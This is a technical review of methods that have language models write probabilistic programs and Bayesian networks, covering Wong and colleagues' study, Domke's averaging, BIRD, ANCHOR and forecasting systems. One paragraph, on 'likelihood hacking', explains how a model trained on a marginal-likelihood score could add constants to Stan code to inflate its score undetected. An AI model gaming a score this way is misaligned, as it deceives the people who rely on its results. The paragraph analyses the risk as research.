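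The architecture can generate several candidates at each stage and keep the one the language model scores highest. In the experiments, each run generated eight versions of the background text and its list of dependencies, but only one translation. The only check on the program was that it ran and returned answers, so a program that misstated the background could pass.

### Rejection sampling

The system does inference by rejection sampling (guess-and-check), which needs no tuning. The runs it keeps are independent samples from the exact posterior, so the only error comes from the limited number of samples. With 1,000 kept runs, a probability near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

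A small modeling choice can matter a lot in the Ness program. In the line that Wong and colleagues print, `took_energy_drink` depends on the athlete but not on the match. If the full program works the same way, the 30% bonus also applies to matches played before the drink. For simplicity, suppose that everyone's strength is 8, 10 or 12 with equal probability, effort never varies, and a coin flip settles ties. Ness won a match before taking the drink. The table shows how many of 900 runs produce that win.

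| Ness's strength | Runs | Kept if the drink affects only later matches | Kept if the drink affects every match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| 12 | 300 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 450 | 800 |

If the program applies the drink only to later matches, the probability that Ness is in the strongest group is 250/450, or 56%. If it applies the drink to every match, the probability is 300/800, or 38%, because the program attributes part of the win to the drink. The forecast for Ness's next match against a random opponent changes only from 96% to 92%, so someone who checked only the forecast would probably miss the mistake.

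Rejection sampling takes longer when the evidence is less probable. In another vignette, Peyton and three others play three tug-of-war matches in pairs. Peyton has a different partner each time and always loses. A program in which this has a probability of 1/8 needs about 8,000 runs to collect 1,000 samples. In Kay's program, each athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any given match, so conditioning on that one injury makes sampling take about 20 times as long. For this reason, Wong and colleagues collected only 500 samples per program for vignettes with added commentary.

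The 5% chance of injury per match has no direct effect on the estimate for Kay, who is injured in every run that the sampler keeps, but it does affect the other athletes. The program lets any athlete pull a muscle in any match, so each of the others has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of an unmentioned injury over three matches. A person hearing the commentary might well assume that the commentator would have mentioned any other injuries.

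### Comparing the programs with people

Wong and colleagues ran three experiments, each leaving more for participants and systems to fill in from their own knowledge.

| Experiment | Background supplied | Participants | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full explanation of how strength, effort and results are related | 78 | 18, on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon |
| 2 | Names of the main variables, with few details | 80 | 18, with the same patterns of results |
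| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus one new detail from another participant | 20 to write details, 20 to judge | 9, on tug-of-war and canoe racing |

The biathlon combines skiing and shooting, so shooting accuracy takes the place of effort. Each vignette came with eight questions. Three were about a lasting trait, such as an athlete's strength, and three were about something that varied between matches. The other two were about who would win a new match and by how much. Participants clicked five times on a scale for each answer, so they could show how uncertain they were or mark two separate possibilities.

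The baselines for the synthesized programs were Llama 3.1 70B answering directly and the same model writing out a chain of thought first. The first two experiments also included a hand-written probabilistic program for each sport. Each system simulated ten participants, and the architecture used a separate program for each one.

Two measures compared the systems with people. R², the squared correlation, measures how closely a system's average answers track people's across questions. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions, and is the average distance probability would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other. Suppose half the participants put an athlete at 20 and half at 80, while a program puts all its probability at 50. The averages are the same, but the Wasserstein distance is 30 points.

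On both measures, the synthesized programs generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. In the first two experiments, they did about as well as the hand-written programs. Llama's own answers were often further from people's, and its direct and chain-of-thought answers were closer to each other than to people's. The gap was wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports work almost identically. Wong and colleagues note that Llama may have seen the tug-of-war problems in training, since those are widely published, whereas they invented the canoe problems. The gap was widest in the third experiment, where the vignettes contained new details.

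For the biathlon, the programs fitted people's judgments only about as well as Llama alone did. Wong and colleagues suggest that the participants, who said they didn't know the sport, may have reasoned differently from both systems, which relied on Llama's background knowledge. This is plausible, but they had not tested it. The third experiment left out the biathlon, so the programs' large advantage in that experiment comes only from sports where they had already done well.

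Llama's most noticeable mistake was overreacting to surprising results. In one biathlon vignette, a pair of athletes beats a third athlete's team in four of five rounds. Llama tended to conclude that the third athlete was stronger and would win the next round. If the stronger team wins 80% of the time, each win multiplies the odds that a team is the stronger one by four, and each loss divides them by four. Starting from even odds, four wins and one loss make the odds 64 to 1 in the pair's favor. A probabilistic program does this weighing automatically. Its answers were smoother and more uncertain than people's, which clustered around particular values.

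### How far the comparison goes

The experiments, like Lew and colleagues' study, measured agreement with people on questions that had no correct answers. The results support the idea that people reason with small mental models, but they don't show that synthesized programs are more accurate about the world.

The architecture also had extra help in this comparison, because its prompt at each stage contained worked examples from other sports, including complete probabilistic programs. For tug-of-war, one of these was the canoe program, which has the same structure. Llama on its own got only the instructions that human participants saw, the vignette and directions for answering. Part of the architecture's advantage may therefore come from the examples rather than from running a program. A fairer test would give the same examples to Llama on its own.

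Llama 3.1 70B is also far behind current models, and Wong and colleagues did not compare their system with a model with a reasoning mode. They expected such models to answer better unaided but also to write better programs, and did not know which effect would be larger. In Potash's tests, the best 2026 models were already nearly coherent on problems of about this size.

The choice of new details in the third experiment probably also favored the programs. The researchers selected 9 of the 81 comments that participants wrote. They excluded people who appeared to have used a language model or whose comment had not changed their own prediction in the requested direction. They then kept only comments about a single athlete and a single event or trait, leaving out comments about general conditions such as rain. A comment about one athlete is easy to turn into a function of that athlete, whereas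 rain might affect everyone differently and require a larger change to the program.

Wong and colleagues read the programs and found errors. Some did not use a canoe team's average speed, although the background text specified it. Many failed to represent that an injury in one match affects only later matches, until the researchers gave the model a library of functions for reasoning about time. The system could rearrange parts from its examples but had trouble writing new ones.

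Other lines in the printed programs contain assumptions that are easy to overlook. One comment describes a canoe racer called Quinn as a newcomer. In the background text that the language model wrote for this comment, an inexperienced racer makes less effort and is "probably" less strong. But the program defines an inexperienced racer as one whose effort and strength are both below fixed thresholds, so a strong newcomer is impossible, no matter how many races Quinn wins. Another program gives weak rowers an 80% chance of making little effort and strong rowers a 5% chance. This makes it hard to explain a strong rower's surprising loss as a lazy day, which is the kind of explanation that the vignettes were designed to test.

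Finally, the programs varied too little. The first two experiments used the same patterns of results but gave different amounts of background, so a system that filled in the gaps in several ways should have given somewhat different answers in each. The table shows the R² between the architecture's average answers in the two experiments.

| Question | Tug-of-war | Canoe racing | Biathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
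| Lasting strength | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Effort or shooting accuracy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Result of a new match | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

People's answers also agreed well between the experiments, but less closely than the model's, especially for canoe racing. Wong and colleagues found that the programs stayed too close to the examples in the prompt. That would explain the model's stable answers and part of the good fit, because the examples encode a structure that the researchers had already chosen.

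*Modeling Open World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, a later version of the study, adds more baselines and versions of the system with parts removed. It reports that the architecture outperformed the language model alone in every experiment. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses probabilistic programs to train language models in inductive reasoning.

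### Averaging over many programs

Pooling the answers of ten simulated participants gives every program the same weight, even if one fits the evidence much worse than the others. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, instead weights each program by how well it predicts the observed data. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and a language model writes many different programs for it. If m is a program and z is the quantity to predict, the answer is

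P(z | data, text) = Σ_m P(m | data, text) × P(z | data, m)

and the weight of each program comes from Bayes' rule:

P(m | data, text) ∝ P(m | text) × P(data | m)

The language model supplies the prior, P(m | text), the probability that it writes program m given the description. The other factor is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the program assigns to the observed data after summing over its latent variables. The system draws programs from the language model and weights each draw by its marginal likelihood alone. It doesn't need to calculate the prior, because more probable programs are already drawn more often.

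One of Domke's examples is a record of rain over 22 days, eight of them rainy, including the last three. Domke reports that 14 of the 21 pairs of neighboring days have the same weather, but in the printed data, 17 do. Two simple programs can show how the weighting works. One treats each day as independent, with an unknown chance of rain. The other gives each day an unknown chance of having the same weather as the day before. Both programs initially treat all values of the unknown chance as equally likely.

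| Program | Probability of the record | Weight | Chance of rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days are independent | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3% | 38% |
| Days tend to repeat | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 97% | 78% |

The plain average of the two forecasts is 58%. The weighted average is 77%, because the record is 28 times as probable under the second program. Domke's full system, which wrote 1,024 programs, gave a plain average of 57% and a weighted average of 79%. Almost all the weight went to one program that modeled dependence over several days.

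In each version of a coin problem, 14 of 20 flips came up heads, but the description of the coin differed. One said that the penny had come straight from the US mint, another that it looked standard at first glance, and a third that it was visibly bent. The posteriors differed accordingly. For example, if the prior for the mint penny is as strong as 500 earlier heads and 500 earlier tails, the estimated chance of heads is 514/1,020, or 50.4%. With a uniform prior, it would be 15/22, or 68%. The language model has learned from its training text that ordinary pennies are nearly fair, and the program expresses this as a prior.

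Domke used Llama 3.3 70B to write programs in Stan, a probabilistic programming language popular with statisticians. Writing 1,024 programs took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The system discarded programs that would not run, and on the hardest problem almost none of them ran.

| Problem | Programs written | Share that ran | Weighted average compared with plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
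| Rain tomorrow | 1,024 | 94% | Forecast rises from 57% to 79% |
| A candidate's popularity, from three pollsters | 1,024 | 56% | Little obvious benefit |
| Next-day temperatures in several cities | 1,024 | 72% | Not obviously better |
| Gold along a rod, 30 tests | 16,384 | 1.2% | Sensible result |
| Gold along a rod, 150 tests | 16,384 | 0.4% | Clearly better |

Domke invented the problems so that the language model could not have memorized their solutions, and judged the results mostly by whether the posteriors looked sensible, without scoring them against known outcomes across many problems. The experiments therefore don't show how often the method is right or whether its probabilities are calibrated. They give clearer evidence that the weighting tends to heavily favor one program. On the polling problem and the larger gold problem, one program received almost all the weight. If every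 generated program is wrong, the least wrong one can still receive almost all the weight, and the result will look much more certain than it should.

The method also works only if the language model writes a good program often enough. Domke shows that the number of programs needed grows with the mismatch between the language model's prior and the posterior over programs. Trouble arises when a program fits the data very well but the language model seldom writes it. If the best program turns up once in 5,000 attempts, a batch of 1,024 will miss it 81% of the time. Domke's method therefore needs a language model that writes a wide variety of programs, which Wong and colleagues' system did not need.

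Weighting by marginal likelihood would probably not have helped much with the sports vignettes. Peyton lost three matches with three different partners. Suppose that strengths follow a normal distribution and that the team with the greater total strength always wins. The differences between the teams' totals are then independent across the three matches, so the probability that Peyton loses all three is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A program that decides every match by a coin flip also gives 1/8, so the two programs would get equal weight, although the first puts Peyton about 1.2 standard deviations below average and the second exactly at average. A person prefers the first because they know that strength matters in tug-of-war. With so little evidence, the choice between programs depends almost entirely on the language model's prior, and questions that rely on world knowledge often come with little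 evidence.

### From grammars to weighted sets of programs

The idea of averaging over automatically written programs is older than language models that can write code. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) used a grammar to define a prior over all the programs in a small specialized language. It then searched them with a Markov chain, a random walk from program to program, and proved that the search converges to the correct posterior under certain conditions. Unlike a grammar, a language model can use a remark that a penny came from the mint, but its prior is implicit in its weights, so nobody can inspect it directly.

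*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary programs, which a system has to identify from examples of their inputs and outputs. It also represents the posterior by a weighted set of programs from a language model, and its prior is the language model's distribution before it is given any answers. To measure the remaining uncertainty, it groups equivalent programs and adds up the weight in each group. This avoids a problem in PPDL, which listed two versions of the same formula as separate answers. The paper's theoretical guarantees apply to the exact posterior, which the system can only approximate, and the system's efficiency in practice depends on the quality of the language model's proposals.

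Using marginal likelihood as a score creates another risk. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) studies a setting in which an "attacker", standing in for a language model in training, sees sample data and writes a probabilistic program. The program's score is the log of its marginal likelihood on held-out data. This score is meaningful only if the program defines a probability distribution over the data. Stan doesn't guarantee that, because it lets a program add any number to its log-probability. A line that adds 10 would multiply the program's weight in Domke's average by about 22,000 without changing its predictions. A language model trained to maximize the score could learn to write such lines, and testing on held-out data would not catch them, because the added number raises the score on any data.

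## Building a Bayesian network from factors the language model names

A program written for a single question can have any structure, but many such programs fail to run, as almost all of them did on Domke's hardest problem. A choice between two outcomes often needs only a simple structure, with one variable for the outcome and one for each relevant factor. Developers can therefore fix the network's form in advance and use the language model only to name the factors and judge them.

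In *BIRD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind. They had noticed that language models judge fully described situations fairly well but give poor probabilities when details are missing. When they asked OpenAI's o1 about four possible sites for a charging station, one at a time, it gave identical probabilities to two pairs of quite different sites.

### From a question to a fitted network

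One of their examples asks whether you can move around more freely while your phone charges if the cord is one foot long or six feet long. BIRD answers such questions in four steps:

1. The language model writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would favor it, and condenses them into factors with possible values. Here the factors are the charger (portable or fixed), the user's range (close to the charger or wide) and the charger's place (carried or left somewhere). The model also labels each value with the outcome it supports.
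2. The system draws 128 random combinations in which every factor has a value, with repeats if there are fewer than 128. The language model rates each one on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the system converts to 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 or 100%. For a portable charger that the user carries and stays close to, the model rated the one-foot cord "likely", or 80%.
3. Each value has one parameter, the probability of the outcome given that value alone. It starts at 75% if the value supports the outcome, 25% if it supports the other one and 50% if it is neutral. The system then adjusts the parameters until the combined probabilities come close to the model's ratings, and a penalty discourages any value from switching sides.
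4. For a new situation, an entailment prompt asks the language model which values the description implies. The system takes a majority vote over three answers and then has the model check the result.

In the charging-station example, a site on a busy highway with no existing stations implies the values "no nearby charging stations" and "on a major travel route". It does not imply nearby restaurants, so the check removes that value. The first three steps happen once per question, and the fitted network then works for any number of situations. A user who disagrees with a parameter can overwrite it.

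### Multiplying the odds

Write p_j for the probability of the outcome given the value of factor j alone. BIRD combines these parameters as follows:

P(outcome | f₁, …, f_N) = Π p_j / (Π p_j + Π (1 − p_j))

The formula multiplies the factors' odds. A parameter of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so two such factors give odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest Bayesian networks, gives the same answer. It has the same structure as the repeated medical test, with factors in place of tests, so it treats the factors as independent given the outcome. Its posterior odds are:

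prior odds × Π [P(f_j | outcome) / P(f_j | other outcome)]

By Bayes' rule, each of these ratios equals the odds after seeing factor j alone, divided by the prior odds. With a prior of 50%, the prior odds are 1, so the combined odds are the product of the individual odds.

Feng and colleagues take the formula from a version of the logarithmic opinion pool, which Bordley derived in 1982 for combining several people's probabilities:

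combined odds = prior odds × Π (odds_j / prior odds)^(w_j)

Each factor takes the place of an expert with weight w_j. If two experts both say 75%, weights of ½ give a combined 75%, which is reasonable if they read the same report. Weights of 1 give 90%, which is reasonable if their evidence is separate. BIRD gives every factor a weight of 1 and sets the prior to 50%. Bordley's derivation also requires that the effect of one factor doesn't depend on the others.

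The phone example violates that requirement. Someone who carries the charger is always close to it, so the charger's place determines the user's range. Fitting can correct some of the resulting double counting. With all three parameters at 0.75, the combination that the model rated at 80% would come out at 96%. If this were the only rating and the three parameters stayed equal, fitting would lower them to about 0.61.

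### Factors the situation leaves open

Suppose that the phone is charging from a power bank in your pocket. The entailment prompt finds that the charger is portable and carried, and both values support the short cord. With the starting parameters, these two factors give 90%. The description does not mention the user's range, so BIRD marginalizes over it and gives each value the same probability:

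P(outcome | situation) = Σ_f P(outcome | f) × Π_j P(f_j | situation)

If the user stays close, the three factors give odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. If the range is wide, they give 3 to 1, or 75%. The average is about 86%, so a factor that nobody mentioned has lowered the answer.

Naive Bayes would have stayed at 90%. The two observed factors make the short cord likely, which makes a close range more likely than a wide one (70% against 30%), and 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.75 is 0.90. BIRD's combination formula matches a network whose factors are independent given the outcome, but its averaging treats them as independent before the outcome is known. These two assumptions cannot both be true when two or more factors carry information about the outcome. Averaging is reasonable when the factors are separate causes of a decision, such as traffic and land prices at a charging site, but the answer then depends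 on how many factors the language model happened to list. With five unmentioned factors of this kind instead of one, the 90% would fall to 76%.

### Agreement with people's comparisons

Feng and colleagues first asked seven people for absolute probabilities, but these people could not agree, so the main test used comparisons. Each item has two conditions that support the same outcome, and people judged which supports it more strongly or whether they are equal. The researchers kept the 350 of 450 pairs on which enough people agreed. Each system gave the outcome's probability under one condition at a time, and the researchers checked whether the order of the two probabilities matched people's judgment.

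They report an F1 score, which balances missed answers against false ones. Because every pair has exactly one label, the overall F1 is the share of pairs where the system agreed with people.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chain of thought | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, shown both conditions at once | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, share of factors that support the outcome | 0.53 |
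| BIRD with Llama 3.1, parameters not fitted | 0.57 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1 | 0.59 |
| BIRD with Llama 2 70B | 0.59 |

The paper's abstract describes BIRD's estimates as 30% better than those of language models alone. The gap between 0.59 and 0.29 is 30 percentage points, so BIRD agreed with people about twice as often as GPT-4 did. But GPT-4's 0.29 is well below the 0.44 that a system would have scored by always picking the first condition. GPT-4 probably scored poorly because language models tend to give round numbers, which produce ties, while people called only 12% of the pairs equal. When GPT-4 could compare the two conditions directly, the gap shrank to 5 points.

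Most of BIRD's gain came from splitting the question into factors. Using the share of factors in favor, without any probabilities, scored 0.53. Fitting the parameters added 2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2.6 points for a score of this size on 350 pairs.

An ordering test also cannot show whether the probabilities are right, so the result supports BIRD's ranking of situations but not its calibration. A system that gives two conditions 51% and 52% scores the same as one that gives them 60% and 95%. As Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Feng and colleagues had no true probabilities to compare with.

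### Choosing between two outcomes

In a second test, the system had to pick the more likely outcome. The baseline was chain of thought with a majority vote over several attempts. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Benchmark | Llama 2, chain of thought | Llama 2, BIRD | Llama 3.1, chain of thought | Llama 3.1, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TODAY (order of events) | 71.5 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
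| PLASMA (revising plans) | 76.8 | 74.0 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| Common2Sense (everyday comparisons) | 93.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 92.3 |

With Llama 3.1, BIRD beat chain of thought by 1.5 to 1.7 points on all three benchmarks. With Llama 2, chain of thought beat BIRD on PLASMA, and it also led by nearly 5 points on Common2Sense. Feng and colleagues examined cases where chain of thought was right and BIRD with Llama 2 was wrong. In 57% of them, the factors did not cover everything relevant in the situation. In 30%, the entailment step chose a wrong value, and in the other 13%, the error came from the calculation.

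They also argue that chain of thought sometimes succeeds for bad reasons. In their example, the model is asked whether habanero or jalapeño peppers make a hotter sauce, given a recipe with a large amount of habanero. It answers habanero because that pepper is much hotter, and gives little weight to the amount. But the pepper's heat settles this question, so relying on it is a good use of world knowledge.

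These figures leave out every case in which the situation matched no factor, which BIRD labels "unknown". With Llama 3.1, such cases made up 19% of PLASMA, 27% of Common2Sense and 34% of TODAY. With Llama 2, they reached 54% on TODAY. The pairwise test excluded them too. Feng and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that the filter does not use the right answer and that a system could fall back on chain of thought for the excluded cases. With that fallback, BIRD's lead with Llama 3.1 on the full benchmarks would shrink to about 1 point.

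### Too few factors, and too many that overlap

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reran BIRD with a newer model, Qwen2.5 72B, on pairs of conditions like those in the original test, expanding the set from 350 pairs to 530 and keeping the unknown cases. BIRD scored only 0.42, although the change of model and pairs may explain part of the drop. It scored 0.53 when forced to match every condition to at least one factor.

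In one example, the question is whether noodles cook more efficiently in hot or in warm water. BIRD produced eleven factors, but none of them matched a condition about cooking at high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature. Three factors were about cooking time, and two had nearly the same name, "Noodle Hydration Process" and "Hydration Process". One factor had the values that hot water shortens the cooking time and that warm water lengthens it. Both are true, but BIRD allows only one value per factor.

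Overlap like this inflates confidence. The condition that hot water reduces the noodles' total time in the water states a single fact, but it matched six values, all in favor of hot water. At the starting parameters, six factors give odds of 3⁶, or 729 to 1. Averaging over the five unmatched factors lowers the probability only to about 98.5%. The same error occurs when repeated positives on a medical test are counted as independent evidence, even though a harmless trait causes all of them.

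### Grouping factors under latent variables

ANCHOR, a system from Qiu and colleagues, generates many more factors and then tries to account for their overlap. The language model writes sentences for and against each outcome in repeated rounds and extracts short factors such as "noodle hydration", up to a target of 80. A clustering algorithm groups the factors by meaning, and the language model gives each group a theme and removes redundant factors. For a new condition, the system searches the three closest groups, takes up to five factors from each, and has the language model vote on which ones apply.

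It then calculates the answer in two ways. One is naive Bayes. The other is a network in which the language model divides the matched factors among latent variables, with arrows from the outcome to each latent variable and from there to its factors. In the noodle example, the latent variables stand for texture, flavor, efficiency, safety and control of the process. The probability of the observed factors E given an outcome is

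P(E | outcome) = Π_i [P(L_i = 1 | outcome) × Π θ_f + P(L_i = 0 | outcome) × Π (1 − θ_f)]

where the inner products run over the observed factors f that belong to latent variable L_i, and θ_f is the probability of factor f when L_i is 1. The final answer is a weighted average of the two results, with weights that Qiu and colleagues set separately for each language model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose all the observed factors belong to one latent variable, which has a probability of 0.8 under the first outcome and 0.2 under the second, and every θ_f is 0.75.

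| Factors observed | Naive Bayes | Latent variable | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 80% | 90% |

The latent variable network cannot give a probability above 80%, however many factors from the same group appear. It treats six signs of faster cooking only as stronger evidence that cooking is faster. Averaging its predictions with those of naive Bayes restores some of the overconfidence.

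### Two probabilities that are easy to swap

To calculate a posterior, a network needs P(factor | outcome), the probability of seeing the factor if the outcome is true. ANCHOR instead prompts the language model for P(outcome | factor) and uses that number as θ_f. These two probabilities can be very different, like the 90% and the 9% in the medical test.

Qiu and colleagues justify the swap by assuming that the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand and that a factor's probability under one outcome is 1 minus its probability under the other. Together, these assumptions make the probability of the factor given an outcome equal to the probability of that outcome given the factor. Naive Bayes needs only the first assumption, because only the ratio of the factor's two probabilities affects the answer.

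The first assumption fails when the language model's estimates already reflect a prior other than 50%. In the medical test example, a well-informed model would put the probability of the condition after one positive result at 9%, or odds of 10 to 99. ANCHOR's naive Bayes would use these odds as the strength of the evidence. For one test it would correctly return 9%, but for two independent positive tests it would multiply 10/99 by itself and return 1%, when the right answer is about 50%. ANCHOR counts the rarity of the condition once for each test, so a second positive result lowers the estimate. Bordley's formula avoids this by dividing each factor's odds by the prior odds, but the division has no effect in BIRD because BIRD sets the prior to 50%. BIRD fits its parameters to ratings of whole combinations of factors, which can correct such an error. ANCHOR queries the language model about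 each factor separately, so it has no such check.

The swap causes a further problem in the latent variable network. The network uses the language model's number for P(outcome | factor) as P(factor | latent variable), although the question was not about the latent variable. In the first row of the table, the language model gave the outcome a 75% probability given the factor, but the network returns 65% when only that factor is observed.

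Qiu and colleagues show that the error in the final log-odds is at most the sum of the errors in the individual factors. They acknowledge that a few badly judged factors can dominate the result, and they limit this effect by keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1 and by averaging the two networks.

### What the denser network gained

On the 530 pairs, ANCHOR with Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.61 and matched 99.95% of the conditions to at least one factor. BIRD with forced matching scored 0.53, and GPT-4 scored 0.56 when shown both conditions at once. ANCHOR's score had a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. ANCHOR also used about a quarter as many tokens as BIRD, because it doesn't check every condition against every factor.

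Removing parts of the system shows how much the latent variables matter. With Qwen2.5 72B, naive Bayes alone scored 0.51, the latent variable network alone 0.56, and the average of the two 0.60. This fits the idea that overlap is a serious problem once there are dozens of factors. But with the smaller Qwen2.5 32B, naive Bayes scored 0.56 and the latent variable network only 0.48. The language model groups the factors into latent variables, so a weaker model may well group them badly.

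High coverage doesn't guarantee good matches either. ANCHOR matched the condition "You're cooking a large quantity of noodles" to nine factors, including both "effective breakdown of starches" and "starch breakdown inefficiency". BIRD had returned "unknown" for this condition, which is arguably the better answer, since the quantity has little bearing on whether to use hot or warm water. Qiu and colleagues warn that fewer unknowns can mean more answers that are confident and wrong.

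They also tested decisions, including whether a document supports a claim, with 100 examples from each of four fact-checking collections. The table gives accuracy, which for fact-checking is averaged over the two possible answers so that guessing scores 0.50. For unaided models, it shows the best result from answering directly or with a chain of thought, with or without a probability.

| Test | Qwen2.5 72B, unaided | Qwen2.5 72B, BIRD | Qwen2.5 72B, ANCHOR | DeepSeek-V3, unaided |
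|---|---|---|---|---|
| TODAY | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| PLASMA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| COVID (scientific claims) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| CNN (news) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

ANCHOR's large gain is on TODAY. On the fact-checking tests it beats the same model unaided by at most 2 points, which could be chance with 100 examples, and on XSum every system was close to guessing. The larger DeepSeek-V3, unaided, did better than ANCHOR on PLASMA and the COVID claims. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the paper does not test whether ANCHOR would help a current reasoning model.

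The system also counted a claim as supported only if its probability was above 90%. If the probabilities were calibrated and wrongly accepting a claim were as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the best threshold would be 50%.

### Checking a model's numbers against published networks

Nafar and colleagues tested whether a language model supplies accurate probabilities, using 80 published Bayesian networks on subjects from medicine to engineering. They gave the model each network's arrows and a description of each variable, and asked it to fill in the probability tables, for instance by estimating how likely a smoker is to have lung cancer. They measured how far its tables were from the published ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

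GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all came closer to the published probability tables than a guess that gives every value the same probability. Asking about each value of a variable separately and then scaling the answers to sum to 1 usually worked best. Estimates taken from token probabilities did worse than random numbers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the corresponding models without a reasoning mode. Claude did best on networks with near-certain probabilities and worst on those with very uncertain ones, a sign of overconfidence.

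Some of these networks may have been in the models' training data. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery (2026)* checked for this by asking GPT-5 nano to list the arrows of several published networks from memory. The model reproduced the textbook "Asia" network well, but only 2 of the 15 arrows in a network about football betting and none in one about property investment. This suggests memorization is a problem mainly for famous examples, though the check covered few networks and one small model.

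The model's estimates were most useful in combination with a little data. Nafar and colleagues treat each estimate as a number of imaginary observations:

p_i = (α × q_i + c_i) / (α + Σ_j c_j)

Here q_i is the model's probability for value i, c_i is the number of real records with that value, and α is the number of records the model's estimate counts as. If the model estimates a 20% chance of a disease, α is 10, and 2 of 5 real patients have the disease, the combined estimate is (2 + 2) / 15, or 27%. Across the 80 networks, the model's estimates plus 3 records came closer to the published tables than 30 records alone. With 10,000 records, the data alone did best.

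Better tables also improved predictions. On nine real datasets, with networks learned from the data and only 10 records to fill in their tables, adding GPT-4o's estimates raised the average classification score from 0.63 to 0.70. The estimates alone scored 0.57, and random guessing scored 0.50.

### Dependence between personal details

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian network in which the factors can depend on one another. Its system, BRANCH, estimates how many people in the world share the personal details in an online post. The language model orders the details, selects the dependencies between them, and estimates each detail's probability given the details it depends on. Multiplying these probabilities together and then by the population gives the estimate.

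One of their posts mentions autism and social anxiety. If 1% of people are autistic and 7% have social anxiety, treating the two as independent implies that 0.07% of people have both. If 40% of autistic people have social anxiety, the correct figure is 0.4%, nearly six times as high. These rates are invented, but o3-mini made this kind of mistake in its chain-of-thought answers.

Zheng and colleagues asked trained annotators to use published statistics to work out reference values for 220 posts and conversations. On 100 groups of known size, the annotators' method was off by 22% on average, so the references are reasonably good. BRANCH came within a factor of five of the reference in 73% of test cases and did better than o3-mini with a chain of thought. The advantage was clearest for texts with four or more details, where there is more to combine. Matching these references is stronger evidence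 of better factual estimates than matching people's preferences, although a factor of five is a generous margin.

### Combining evidence about future events

Forecasts offer another reference that does not depend on anyone's opinion, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, deal with overlap in this setting by removing it before they calculate. Their system collects chains of causes that lead to an event and drops any chain that shares too many links with a stronger one on the same side. It combines the rest with a noisy-OR, which is the probability that at least one of several independent causes succeeds:

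p = 1 − Π (1 − strength of chain)

Three chains of strength 0.5 combine to give 87.5%. If two of them rest on the same links, they count as one and the result is 75%. The system does this separately for evidence for and against the event, then averages the result with the language model's own forecast, giving the chains more weight when they are numerous and strong. Liu and colleagues report better calibration and accuracy than 13 other methods, using models from 2024 and early 2025.

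*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses naive Bayes with newer models. Its system, AuditForecast, first looks for a standard quantitative model, such as one for stock prices, and calculates a base probability from current data. The language model then names factors that this calculation leaves out, merges or discards those with the same underlying cause, and estimates how much each one multiplies the odds. If the base probability is 40% (odds of 0.667), a factor of 1.5 in favor and one of 0.8 against give odds of 0.667 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, or a probability of 44%. The language model estimates the strength of the evidence directly (in the medical test example, the factor of 10 rather than the resulting probability of 9%), so the base probability enters the calculation only once.

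Cao and colleagues tested the system on 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table compares GPT-5.4 forecasting after its own web searches, the prediction market price at the time, and GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast.

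| Market and subject | GPT-5.4 with search | Market price | GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, stocks | 0.106 | 0.127 | 0.095 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.126 |
| Polymarket, sports | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| Kalshi, finance | 0.059 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| Kalshi, entertainment | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.094 |
| Kalshi, sports | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.212 |

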